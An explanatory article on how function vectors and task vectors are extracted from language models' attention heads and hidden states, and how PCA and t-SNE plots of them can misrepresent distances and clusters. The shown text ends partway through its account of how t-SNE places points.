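# Reading clusters and distances in low-dimensional plots of language model function vectors

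## What a function vector is and how it becomes a point on a plot

A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity to represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word or naming the capital of a country. To get one, they run the model on prompts that demonstrate the task and combine some of the resulting activations. If they then add the vector to the model's activations while it processes a prompt with no demonstrations, the model will often perform the task. Vectors from one model all have the same number of entries, so researchers can collect vectors for many tasks, reduce them to two or three dimensions and plot them as points. Whether neighbouring points represent tasks that the model treats as similar depends first on what the points are, because researchers have plotted at least three different objects under the names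 "function vector" and "task vector".

The idea grew out of research on in-context learning, which is a model's performing a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty". Models of the transformer type process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector for each token, its hidden state, which every layer updates. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, a hidden state has 4,096 entries and passes through 28 layers. Each layer adds to it the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, and the outputs of 16 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For the last token of a prompt,

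$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ the feed-forward output and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final state. Only the heads move information between tokens, so whatever the model gathers from the examples has to reach the last token through them.

### Three constructions

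Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, went looking for the heads that do this work. They ran GPT-J on 100 prompts per task, each with ten correct examples followed by a query, and averaged every head's output at the last token. Call that average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ of layer $\ell$ on task $t$. Then they spoiled some prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any consistent rule. On a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$ the model usually gives the right answer $y$ a lower probability. The researchers overwrote the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts, left everything else alone, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

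$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging it over 25 spoiled prompts per task and over 18 tasks gives each head one score. GPT-J has 448 heads, and the ten with the highest scores make up a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector of a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

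$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

Ten is a practical choice, since accuracy on most tasks rose little beyond that number. For larger models, Todd and colleagues used more heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ten heads sit in different layers, mostly early to middle ones, but their outputs can be added because each writes into the same 4,096-dimensional space. Every task uses the same ten heads, so two function vectors on a plot can differ only in what those heads output.

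*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses a whole hidden state instead. The prompts have the form of the "hot → cold" example and end in an arrow. After the examples, Hendel and colleagues put an unrelated dummy query, such as "Plum", to keep the real query out of the vector. They also tried blocking attention to the query altogether, but that worked badly. They recorded the hidden state at the final arrow after a middle layer, and called it the task vector. To test it, they ran the model on a new query and an arrow with no examples, and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the task vector. They chose the layer by measuring accuracy on a development set. The name "task vector" can be confusing because they borrowed it from earlier work on directions in a model's weights, whereas their task vectors are hidden states.

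The two preprints appeared on the same day, as Todd and colleagues point out on the web page for their paper.

The third and simplest construction is the averaged-state vector, which requires no selection of heads. Before they turned to individual heads, Todd and colleagues computed it by averaging the complete hidden state at the last token, at one layer, over a task's prompts. Unrolling the formula for $h_\ell$ shows that by layer 12 this state is the sum of the token's initial embedding, about a dozen feed-forward outputs and the outputs of about two hundred heads. The function vector keeps only ten such head outputs, so it leaves out much that all prompts share regardless of task.

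| | Function vector | Task vector | Averaged-state vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | outputs of a few causally chosen heads, from several layers | whole hidden state at one middle layer | whole hidden state at one layer |
| Token | last token of the prompt | arrow after a dummy query | last token of the prompt |
| Averaging | over a task's prompts | none | over a task's prompts |
| Injection | adds the vector to the state | replaces the state | adds the vector to the state |

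Later papers do not always follow these columns. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation* does, taking function vectors from selected heads and task vectors from the running hidden state. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), however, describes task vectors as averages of hidden states at the arrow token over many prompts, which combines the token Hendel and colleagues used with the averaging in the third column. The loose sense of "function vector" covers all of these, so readers cannot tell from the name on a plot how its vectors were computed.

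### How much the construction matters

A common test is to inject the vector into the model's hidden state and see whether the output changes as it should. Todd and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J with six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, singular to plural). When the prompt contained a query but no examples (the zero-shot condition), GPT-J alone answered correctly 5.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 9.5% with the averaged-state vector and to 57.5% with the function vector. They counted only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten examples, so the 57.5% is best read as the share of the model's ability that the function vector recovers.

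The gap between the two vectors was much smaller on prompts with shuffled answers. GPT-J's accuracy on these prompts was 39.1% without a vector, 79.5% with the averaged-state vector and 90.8% with the function vector. The cruder vector probably does nearly as well here because shuffled examples, unlike a bare query, still show the format and the kind of word that should come out.

Whole hidden states can carry substantial information about the task, despite the 9.5% result. The same kind of vector, added at layer 12, brought GPT-J to 24.3% on antonyms. Hendel and colleagues, who also used whole states, kept about 80–90% of ordinary in-context accuracy across their models, compared with 10–20% for the models with no examples and no vector. In GPT-J, their method raised accuracy on capitals from 19% to 72%, compared with 80% for the full prompt. These results are not directly comparable with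 Todd and colleagues' because the tasks and prompts differ, Hendel and colleagues tuned the layer, and, most importantly, they replaced the state whereas Todd and colleagues added to it. Adding a whole average state duplicates everything that prompts have in common, and the later layers may handle that badly. Todd and colleagues' comparison in GPT-J therefore ranks the vectors by how well they work when added to the state, and is weaker evidence of how much each contains.

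The layer of injection matters at least as much. Todd and colleagues usually added the function vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J. Across tasks and models, the effect was strongest at early and middle layers and almost absent at late ones. In the largest Llama 2, accuracy drops sharply after layer 48 of 80. They argue that the vector triggers later computation rather than directly raising the probability of the answer words, which should work just as well near the end. Hendel and colleagues also found a peak at middle layers. They inject their vector at the same layer they extract it from, so a poor layer for one is also a poor layer for the other. A plot of hidden states from a late layer may still show clear groups, but there is no reason to expect those vectors to make the model perform the task.

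Averages over tasks hide large differences between them. The function vector recovered 83.2% on capitals but 19.7% on the past tense, and it had almost no effect on a few tasks outside the main six, including synonyms and sentiment. A plot would show all of these tasks as points of the same size. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a sensible criterion, which is to count a task vector as formed only if injecting it yields accuracy close to that of the full prompt and better than that of a prompt with no examples. A plot would be much easier to trust if it reported the accuracy after injection beside each point.

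### What later work confirmed and revised

The idea comes from 2023 results on models that were modest even then, but the central claim about heads has held up. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested heads by disabling them rather than by injection. They replaced the heads' outputs with an average over tasks and measured the drop in in-context accuracy. They did this in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, choosing heads on one group of tasks and testing on another. Removing the heads that score highest on Todd and colleagues' measure reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing those that rank high on Todd and colleagues' measure reduced accuracy about as little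 as removing heads at random. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. These results suggest that the heads selected by the measure do carry out much of in-context learning, but they don't show how the heads' outputs lie relative to one another.

The causal score does not pick out a unique function vector for a task. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) varied the choice of heads and the construction of the vector separately. In their alternative method, they predict a head's output at the final token from its average behaviour over a large body of ordinary text, then subtract this prediction from the head's average output on the task. They use the difference as the vector and rank the heads by its size.

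In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the two rankings shared only two or three of their ten heads, and neither was better on every task. On capitals, the causally chosen heads reached 91% accuracy and the other heads 1%. On translation into French, the causally chosen heads with Todd and colleagues' plain sum scored 0%, while the other heads scored 38%. The best result for a task usually came from combining parts of the two methods. With the causally chosen heads, subtracting the prediction raised accuracy from 57% to 82% on antonyms and from 7% to 38% on currencies. In GPT-J, the two methods tied and their head selections overlapped more, which suggests that Todd and colleagues' method suits GPT-J, the model it was originally used on.

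If every task uses the same heads and every prompt ends in the same token, the prediction to subtract is the same vector for all tasks. Subtracting it shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the distances between points unchanged. Two maps could therefore look identical even though one set of vectors works far better than the other when injected. Using different heads can rearrange the map entirely, and Gemma-2-2B has at least two defensible selections of heads with little in common.

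Adler and colleagues also injected their vectors into GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than the ones Todd and colleagues had tried. With the vector for capitals, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but it was almost never the right one. At that size, the vector seems to determine the category of the answer but not the mapping from country to city. A point labeled "country–capital" may therefore represent less of the task in one model than in another.

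The most important revision for reading clusters concerns prompt format. Todd and colleagues had reported good evidence that function vectors are robust to format. When they injected the vectors into prompts with 20 other templates, average zero-shot accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. But they extracted all the vectors from a single question-and-answer template and varied only the prompts that received them. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the prompts from which they extracted the vectors. They wrote each of seven relations, such as antonym and singular–plural, as open-ended examples in English, as open-ended examples in another language and as multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles to each other. Injected into an open-ended prompt, a multiple-choice antonym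 vector mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose outputs group by relation regardless of format, but the top five of these included none of the top five causal heads in any of the four models they tested. The two findings about format are compatible, because a vector can work in many formats and still reflect the format of the prompts it came from.

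### What one point stands for

Todd and colleagues computed one vector per task by averaging over prompts, so a plot of six tasks has six points. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors for each of their 18 tasks, each from its own set of examples and its own dummy query, and plotted every vector as a separate point. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the selected heads for each prompt without averaging first, which gave them one vector per prompt and 1,050 in all.

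Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, also work with single prompts, and their results show what averaging removes. They let the last token attend to only one example and the query, recorded the function vector $v_i$ that resulted, and repeated this for each example in the prompt. The vector for the full prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum,

$$v(p) \approx \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

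with an average cosine of at least 0.925 between the sum and the real vector. The weights are not equal. On ordinary prompts the heads attend more to later examples, and when some examples fit more than one rule, they attend more to those that fit only one. Two points for the same task may therefore lie apart because their prompts had different examples, or perhaps the same examples in another order.

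Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. If the prompts are independent draws, the scatter of a mean over 100 of them is a tenth of the scatter of single prompts. The position of a task's average is therefore fairly reliable, but it hides how far the individual prompts spread around it, and two averages can be clearly separated even when their prompts overlap heavily. A plot of single extractions shows the spread, but its groups will often just be the tasks themselves, with 50 points each. Hendel and colleagues used such a plot to check that vectors for one task stay together when the examples change. A plot with one average per task has only a single pair of points for judging whether antonyms lie near synonyms.

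A vector extracted at one token may capture only part of the task information the model uses. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares replacing the state at the last arrow in the prompt with replacing the state at every arrow, each with its own vector. It reports better accuracy for the second method in Llama-13B and Pythia-12B. A plot of last-arrow states evidently leaves out some usable information about the task at other tokens.

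By the time a vector becomes a point, then, somebody has made a series of choices, and a caption ought to give them:

- the model, since a vector may carry a full mapping in one and only a category in another;
- the construction, with the layer for a whole hidden state or the list of heads for a sum;
- the token position, usually the last token or the separator before the answer;
- the prompts: their format, the number and order of examples, whether the query is real or a dummy, and whether the researchers kept only prompts that the model answers correctly;
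- the projection from thousands of dimensions down to two, commonly principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, or t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep near neighbours together.

Researchers make some of these choices by testing which option works best. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the standard methods need labelled examples to pick their layer or heads, and uses 32 per task when it reproduces Hendel and colleagues' method. If the best layer differs between tasks, a plot of the selected vectors mixes layers, and two points may lie apart only because one came from layer 10 and the other from layer 14.

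## What a linear projection keeps and what it discards

A two-dimensional PCA plot of function vectors from GPT-J keeps two of 4,096 directions and discards the rest. The projection can shrink the distance between two vectors but cannot increase it. Two vectors are therefore at least as far apart as their points on the plot, and they may be far apart even if their points overlap.

### From vectors to coordinates

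The first step is to subtract the mean of all the vectors from each one, which leaves every distance unchanged. The second step is to find the direction along which the centred vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ spread out most. If $a$ is a vector of length one, the position of $x_i$ along it is $a^\top x_i$, and the variance of these positions is $a^\top S a$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the data. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis*, maximising this variance while holding the length of $a$ at one leads to the equation

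$$S a = \lambda a.$$

So the best direction is an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Each vector's positions along the first two components become its horizontal and vertical coordinates in the plot.

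If $a$ solves the equation, so does $-a$. Two programs can therefore draw mirror images of the same plot, and a task's position on the left or at the top has no meaning by itself.

Two points always lie on a line and three in a plane, as Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Principal component analysis*, so $n$ centred vectors have at most $n-1$ components with any variance. Six task averages from GPT-J occupy at most five dimensions, however many entries each vector has. A flat plot of only three tasks is always exact.

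### Why distances can only shrink

Let the two kept directions be the columns of a matrix $M$. They have length one and are at right angles, so $M^\top M = I$, and $P = MM^\top$ is the orthogonal projection onto their plane. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, write $w = u - v$ and split it into a part in the plane and a part outside it, $w = Pw + (I-P)w$. Because $P$ is symmetric and $P^2 = P$, the two parts are at right angles:

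$$(Pw)^\top (I-P)w = w^\top (P - P^2) w = 0.$$

Pythagoras' theorem then gives

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|P(u-v)\|^2 + \|(I-P)(u-v)\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the squared distance on the plot, since the plotted difference $M^\top w$ has the same length as $Pw$. The second term is the squared length of the discarded part. It cannot be negative, so the distance on the plot is a lower bound on the distance in the full space. The plot does not show how far the true distance exceeds this bound, because that depends on the discarded part.

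The same bound holds for any two perpendicular directions of length one, not only principal components. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE give no such bound. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (Cunningham and Ghahramani, 2014) describes it as an advantage of orthogonal projections that they do not artificially create or exaggerate many types of structure. They never exaggerate the distance between two points, but they can make groups look tighter than they are by shrinking the distances within groups much more than the distances between them.

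### Four vectors on a plane

A small example shows both effects. Take four vectors with three entries each:

$$A=(10,0,3),\quad B=(10,0,-3),\quad C=(-10,1,0),\quad D=(-10,-1,0).$$

Their mean is zero, so they are already centred. The squared entries add up to 400 in the first position, 2 in the second and 18 in the third, and the covariances between positions are zero. The principal components are therefore the original axes in the order first, third, second, and they account for 95.2%, 4.3% and 0.5% of the total sum of squares, 420.

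A plot of the first two components shows 99.5% of the variance. It puts $A$ at $(10,3)$, $B$ at $(10,-3)$, and both $C$ and $D$ at $(-10,0)$, although $C$ and $D$ are 2 apart. A plot of only the first component still shows 95.2% of the variance, but $A$ and $B$ also coincide, although they are 6 apart, and the four vectors look like two perfectly tight pairs.

| Pair | True distance | On two components | Discarded | On one component | Discarded |
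|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A or B and C or D | 20.25 | 20.22 | 1 | 20 | 3.16 |

The plotted and discarded distances combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so a discarded distance of 1 makes almost no difference to a pair that is 20 apart. Either plot therefore supports the conclusion that $A$ is far from $C$. The whole distance between $C$ and $D$ is discarded, so both plots show them at the same point even though they differ, despite the high percentage of variance.

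### A compromise over all pairs

PCA does have a property that concerns distances, but it holds for all pairs taken together. For centred vectors,

$$\sum_{i<j} \|x_i - x_j\|^2 = n \sum_i \|x_i\|^2,$$

because the cross terms cancel when the vectors sum to zero. In the example, both sides equal 1,680, which is 4 times 420. The same identity applies to the discarded parts, so the squared distance lost over all pairs is $n$ times the variance total left off the plot. PCA makes that total as small as possible, and with it the loss over all pairs. In the example the loss is 8 out of 1,680. No other plane loses less.

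Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, state the same criterion for classical multidimensional scaling, which starts from a table of distances rather than from the vectors. When those are straight-line distances, it produces the same map as PCA. A PCA plot of function vectors therefore contains no information beyond the pairwise distances. For a handful of tasks, a researcher could print those distances instead.

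Minimising the total loss is different from drawing each distance as accurately as possible. Turning the plane in the example by 30 degrees around its long axis gives a plot with $C$ and $D$ 1 apart and $A$ and $B$ 5.2 apart. This plot is more accurate on individual distances, with squared errors that add up to 1.7 over the six pairs, compared with 4.0 for PCA. But it loses 24 of the 1,680 in squared distance, three times as much as PCA. Cunningham and Ghahramani treat the two aims as separate optimisation problems. *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression* (2020) similarly distinguishes fitting the individual squared distances from classical scaling, and notes that the solutions agree only when a perfect fit exists.

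PCA therefore guarantees nothing about the proportion of a single pair's distance that survives. The share of variance on the plot does set a ceiling on the discarded distance, but a loose one. If the plot shows a share $q$ of the variance, the squared discarded distance of any pair is at most

$$(1-q)(n-1) \times \text{the mean squared distance between pairs}.$$

In the worst case, the whole loss falls on two vectors that lie off the plane in opposite directions, as $C$ and $D$ do. For 18 tasks and a plot that keeps 90% of the variance, the factor is $0.1 \times 17 = 1.7$. Two tasks plotted at the same point could then be about 1.3 times as far apart in the full space as a typical pair. With 900 single-prompt vectors, the ceiling is too high to be useful.

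### What the explained variance can support

The share of variance shown on the plot, called explained variance, is the sum of the kept eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Jolliffe and Cadima call it a fundamental tool for judging a low-dimensional picture, and mention 70% as a common but subjective cut-off for how many components to keep. *Comprehensive review of dimensionality reduction algorithms* gives 90–95% as the usual rule, but notes that this rule relies on high variance being useful, which can fail in language data.

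The percentage of variance that a plot shows is hard to interpret without the number of points. If six task vectors are all equally far from one another, their variance divides equally among five components, and a two-dimensional plot shows 40% of it. A plot of six tasks that shows 45% would therefore hardly be evidence of any structure. With 18 equally distant tasks, the figure falls to 12%. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, so in either plot some tasks must appear closer together than others. The same review recommends parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random or permuted data and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger.

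Percentages of variance from task averages also can't be compared with those from single prompts. Greenacre and colleagues give an example with 2,308 gene measurements for each of 63 childhood tumours of four types. When they ran PCA on the individual tumours, two components carried 28.5% of the variance, and two of the types overlapped substantially. They then ran PCA on the four type averages and projected the individual tumours onto the resulting plane. The four types no longer overlapped, and the percentages were much higher because variation within a type no longer counted. A map of function vectors with one average per task also leaves out variation within each task, so its high percentage describes only the differences between averages.

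A PCA plot can hide a group even when the total explained variance is reported accurately. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies PCA to vectors that describe tokens rather than tasks. Six components carried 99.2% of the variance, and from the third onwards each carried a similar amount. UMAP, a nonlinear method, had shown spacing tokens in a separate "fin" in the same data. In a three-dimensional PCA plot the fin disappeared, and its tokens lay in the densest visible part of the cloud. A streak of numeric tokens appeared only in the fifth component. The streak is stronger evidence of hidden structure than the fin, because it appears in a linear component that the three-dimensional plot leaves out, while a nonlinear map can exaggerate a separation.

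There is also little reason to show one component and omit another that carries nearly the same variance. When the variances are exactly equal, any rotation of the two directions is an equally good solution, so near equality, a small change in the data can rotate the axes or swap their order. If components 2 and 3 are this close, a plot of components 1 and 2 needs a second plot of components 1 and 3. In *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction*, Nguyen and Holmes (2019) recommend plotting several such combinations when the leading components explain too little of the variance, and warn that the strongest signal is sometimes a confounding factor. For function vectors, prompt format is an obvious candidate, because Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were far apart.

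### Rescaled axes and three-dimensional views

The lower bound holds for an orthogonal projection drawn to scale, but not for a whitened plot, which divides each component by its standard deviation so that all axes have the same spread. In the example, whitening puts $A$ and $B$ 2.8 apart and $A$ and $C$ 2.4 apart, although the true distances are 6 and 20.2. If the plot included the third component, $C$ and $D$ would also be 2.8 apart, which is more than their true distance of 2. Cunningham and Ghahramani note that a map with a whitening term is no longer an orthogonal projection. Readers may also miss the whitening, because some PCA plots use unscaled scores. Jolliffe and Cadima explain that distances between these scores are proportional to Mahalanobis distances, which measure each direction relative to the spread of the data along it.

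Standardising the entries before PCA makes sense when they are in different units. Greenacre and colleagues standardise their survey data because life expectancy in years would otherwise dominate indicators that run from 0 to 1. The entries of a hidden state do not differ in units, and Nguyen and Holmes advise against equalising the variances of such data because this shrinks strong signals and inflates entries with no signal. A standardised plot still gives a lower bound on distance, but the distance is between the standardised vectors, and the plot's components can differ from those of the original data.

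Unequal axis scales distort distances in a similar way. Many programs stretch a plot to fill a square, which in the example would make the 6 units between $A$ and $B$ look as long as the 20 units between the left and right sides. Nguyen and Holmes simulated two groups of points that differ along the first component. On a square plot, and on a rectangular one with the wrong proportions, the points seemed to form an upper and a lower cluster that did not match the true groups. The correct groups appeared once a unit had the same length on both axes. A reader can correct for unequal scales if the axes are numbered, but the numbers don't show whether the data were whitened, so the caption has to mention whitening.

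Printing a three-dimensional plot on a page adds a second projection, set by the viewing angle, and the percentages on the three axes don't describe what remains after it. A three-dimensional plot of the four vectors contains 100% of the variance, but viewed along the long axis, the picture shows only 4.8%, and $A$ looks closer to $C$ than to $B$. The lower bound still holds after this second projection if the drawing has no perspective, but a reader who sees two groups overlap can't tell whether they overlap in three dimensions or only from that angle. A rotatable plot solves this problem, as does a set of flat plots that each show two components.

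### A different set of tasks gives a different map

The components come from the data, so a task's position depends on which other tasks are in the plot. Suppose we add $E=(0,5,0)$ and $F=(0,-5,0)$ to the four vectors. The squared entries in the second position now add up to 52, compared with 18 in the third, so the second position replaces the third as an axis of the plot. The new plot shows 96.2% of the variance. $C$ and $D$ are now 2 apart on it and $A$ and $B$ coincide, although none of the four original vectors has changed.

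Including unequal numbers of vectors has the same effect. If the researcher leaves out $E$ and $F$ but includes ten copies each of $C$ and $D$ and one each of $A$ and $B$, the second component again turns towards the difference between $C$ and $D$. Similarly, if a collection has a dozen translation tasks and two arithmetic tasks, the projection will give more weight to differences among the translation tasks.

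This problem occurs in real genetic data. *A Genome-Wide Scan of Ashkenazi Jewish Crohn's Disease Suggests Novel Susceptibility Loci* first applied PCA to the study participants together with reference samples from several continents. The first component separated Africans from everyone else, and the second separated East Asians from the remaining groups. The study then reran PCA without the African and East Asian samples, and the first component separated European from Jewish ancestry. Both plots are correct, but the first component means something different in each, and the second plot was more useful for checking the participants' ancestry.

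Elhaik (2022) takes a much harsher view in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*. After twelve test cases with human populations and a simple model based on colours, he concludes that PCA results can be artefacts of the data and that researchers can easily manipulate them to produce the outcome they want. A claim about two tasks therefore shouldn't rest on their being neighbours in one plot with one selection of tasks, though not every choice of sample is suspect and the lower bound still holds for each plot. Rerunning PCA with each task left out in turn is a useful check that takes little compute.

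Another option is to project the new tasks onto the old plane as what Greenacre and colleagues call supplementary points. The original tasks stay where they were, and the lower bound applies to the new ones too. But the old plane may not show the differences that the new tasks introduce. For example, $E$ and $F$ are 10 apart but would both land at the origin.

### Arches

Some PCA plots show the points along an arch or horseshoe, which invites a reading of the second axis as a second property of the data. Often there is only one property. Consider five vectors, each of which adds a 1 in a new position to the one before it:

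$$(0,0,0,0),\ (1,0,0,0),\ (1,1,0,0),\ (1,1,1,0),\ (1,1,1,1).$$

The squared distance between any two of the five vectors is the number of steps between them. On the first two components they lie at $(-0.97, 0.44)$, $(-0.60, -0.17)$, $(0, -0.54)$, $(0.60, -0.17)$ and $(0.97, 0.44)$, and the plot shows 83.5% of the variance. The first and last vectors are the furthest apart, but the plot puts them at the same height, with the middle vector at the bottom. Someone who didn't know how the vectors arose could easily conclude that the ends share a property that the middle lacks.

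Diaconis and colleagues studied such shapes in the 2005 voting records of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed in 669 votes and transformed the result so that large distances counted for less. Multidimensional scaling placed the members on two horseshoes, one per party, and PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture. They then proved that members spaced evenly along a single left–right line would produce a horseshoe when only the distances between near neighbours were accurate. If all the distances were accurate, the method would recover a straight line. They explain that, for distance tables of this kind, the first component increases steadily along the order and the second rises and falls once, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

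The order along a horseshoe can be informative even when its second axis is not a separate property. In the voting data, the order mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each member was, with some exceptions among the Republicans. Two Republicans with the same 15% rating ranked 248th and 373rd because they took the liberal side on completely different votes among the 20 rated. The map reflected how often members voted alike, which is related to ideology but not the same.

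Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a similar problem in neuroscience. Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording also show that a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components, so the components alone don't determine the shape of the data.

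Function vectors could form an arch whenever they have a natural order, as when they come from prompts with one, two, three and more examples. Hidden states from successive layers are also likely to form one, since each layer adds to the state before it. If the additions are about equally large and roughly at right angles to each other, the states will lie on an arch like the one formed by the five vectors above, whatever the model is computing.

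A curve can still be a real finding. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines attention heads that track how much of a required length remains. A head compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier ones. The paper plots both on three principal components, where the points lie along a one-dimensional curve. Cosine similarities had already shown that keys for a given length align best with queries at the matching position, so the evidence for the ordering doesn't depend on the plot.

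An arch can also hide a second property. *Manifold learning* (2023) describes how nonlinear methods that use eigenvectors, such as diffusion maps, can turn a long, thin strip into a parabola that no longer shows the strip's width. PCA doesn't bend a flat strip, but the width can still be lost if it lies along a discarded component. Plotting the later components against the order of the points can reveal such a loss. If these components only oscillate more quickly, the order probably accounts for them, but if one of them separates tasks at the same place in the order, the arch has hidden a real difference.

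### What to report with a plot

A caption should give the explained variance of each axis, the number of vectors behind it, and any whitening or standardisation. The text should give the true distance and the discarded distance for every pair it discusses. The second follows from the first and the plot,

$$d_{\text{discarded}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{full}}^2 - d_{\text{plot}}^2},$$

provided that the plot is an orthogonal projection of the same vectors. A sentence about $C$ and $D$ would then read "they coincide on the plot, with a discarded distance of 2 out of 2", and nobody would take them for the same vector. Eighteen tasks have only 153 pairs, so a full table fits easily in an appendix.

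Some recent papers on language models include PCA plots but don't use them to measure similarity or clustering. *Representations in Motion* (2026) plots activations from every layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with PCA but computes all its similarities in the full space. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) takes no clustering statistic from its PCA plots of a small Gemma model. At one layer, it also measures how closely the first component tracks vector length, and repeats the analysis after scaling all the vectors to the same length. This check is useful for function vectors too, because a first component that mainly tracks length would put two tasks far apart even if their vectors pointed in the same direction.

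## When a visible group is a real cluster

A group of points on a plot of function vectors can support two different claims. If the points are vectors for one task, extracted from different prompts, the group is evidence that the vector is stable, meaning that it depends more on the task than on the examples in the prompt. If the points stand for different tasks, the group is evidence that the model represents those tasks similarly, as a family such as translation or changes of word form. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, because fifty antonym vectors may lie almost on top of one another whether or not the synonym vectors are nearby.

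### Fifty vectors for each of 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues made both claims in 2023, in the first well-known case. Six of their 18 tasks were algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. The other three categories were translation, linguistic changes (plurals, verb forms, antonyms) and factual knowledge, with four tasks each. They took 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, an open model. On a t-SNE plot, each task formed its own cluster. In a second plot, coloured by category, tasks of the same category appeared close together. Hendel and colleagues took this as further evidence that the vectors capture an understanding of the task.

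Each task also has two histograms. One shows the distances between the task's own 50 vectors (1,225 pairs), and the other shows the distances from those vectors to the vectors of the other 17 tasks (42,500 pairs). Distances within a task were smaller than distances between tasks. The text does not specify the distance measure or give a summary statistic, but the comparison uses the vectors themselves rather than their positions on a plot, so it directly supports the claim about stability.

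The histograms cannot support the claim about families because they pool all the other tasks, so a Spanish-to-English vector and an alphabet vector count the same when compared with the French-to-English vectors. Pooling also hides close pairs of tasks. A single neighbouring task contributes only 1/17 of the second histogram, about 6%, so two tasks could overlap completely and add only a small bump at short distances. Hendel and colleagues could have tested the claim about families with data they already had by splitting the second histogram into tasks of the same category and tasks of other categories.

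### How t-SNE places the points

The evidence for families is therefore the t-SNE plot alone. t-SNE turns distances into neighbour weights and then looks for a flat layout with similar weights. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the steps as follows. For each vector $x_i$, every other vector $x_j$ gets a weight that depends on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the two:

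$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from vector to vector. The user sets a number called the perplexity, roughly how many neighbours each vector should have, and the program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the weights spread over about that many. It then combines the two directions into one weight per pair, $P_{ij} = (P_{i|j}+P_{j|i})/2n$. The plotted points $y_i$ get weights from a different function, which falls off more slowly with distance:

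$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

Finally, the program moves the points to make $\sum P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$ as small as it can. Neighbours placed far apart on the plot have a large $P$ and a small $Q$, so they add a lot to this sum. Pairs with a $P$ near zero add almost nothing and affect the layout only through a general repulsion between all points.

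The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot means little. t-SNE adapts each $\sigma_i$ to the local density so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. It therefore tends to draw tasks at similar sizes, whether their function vectors are tightly or loosely grouped.

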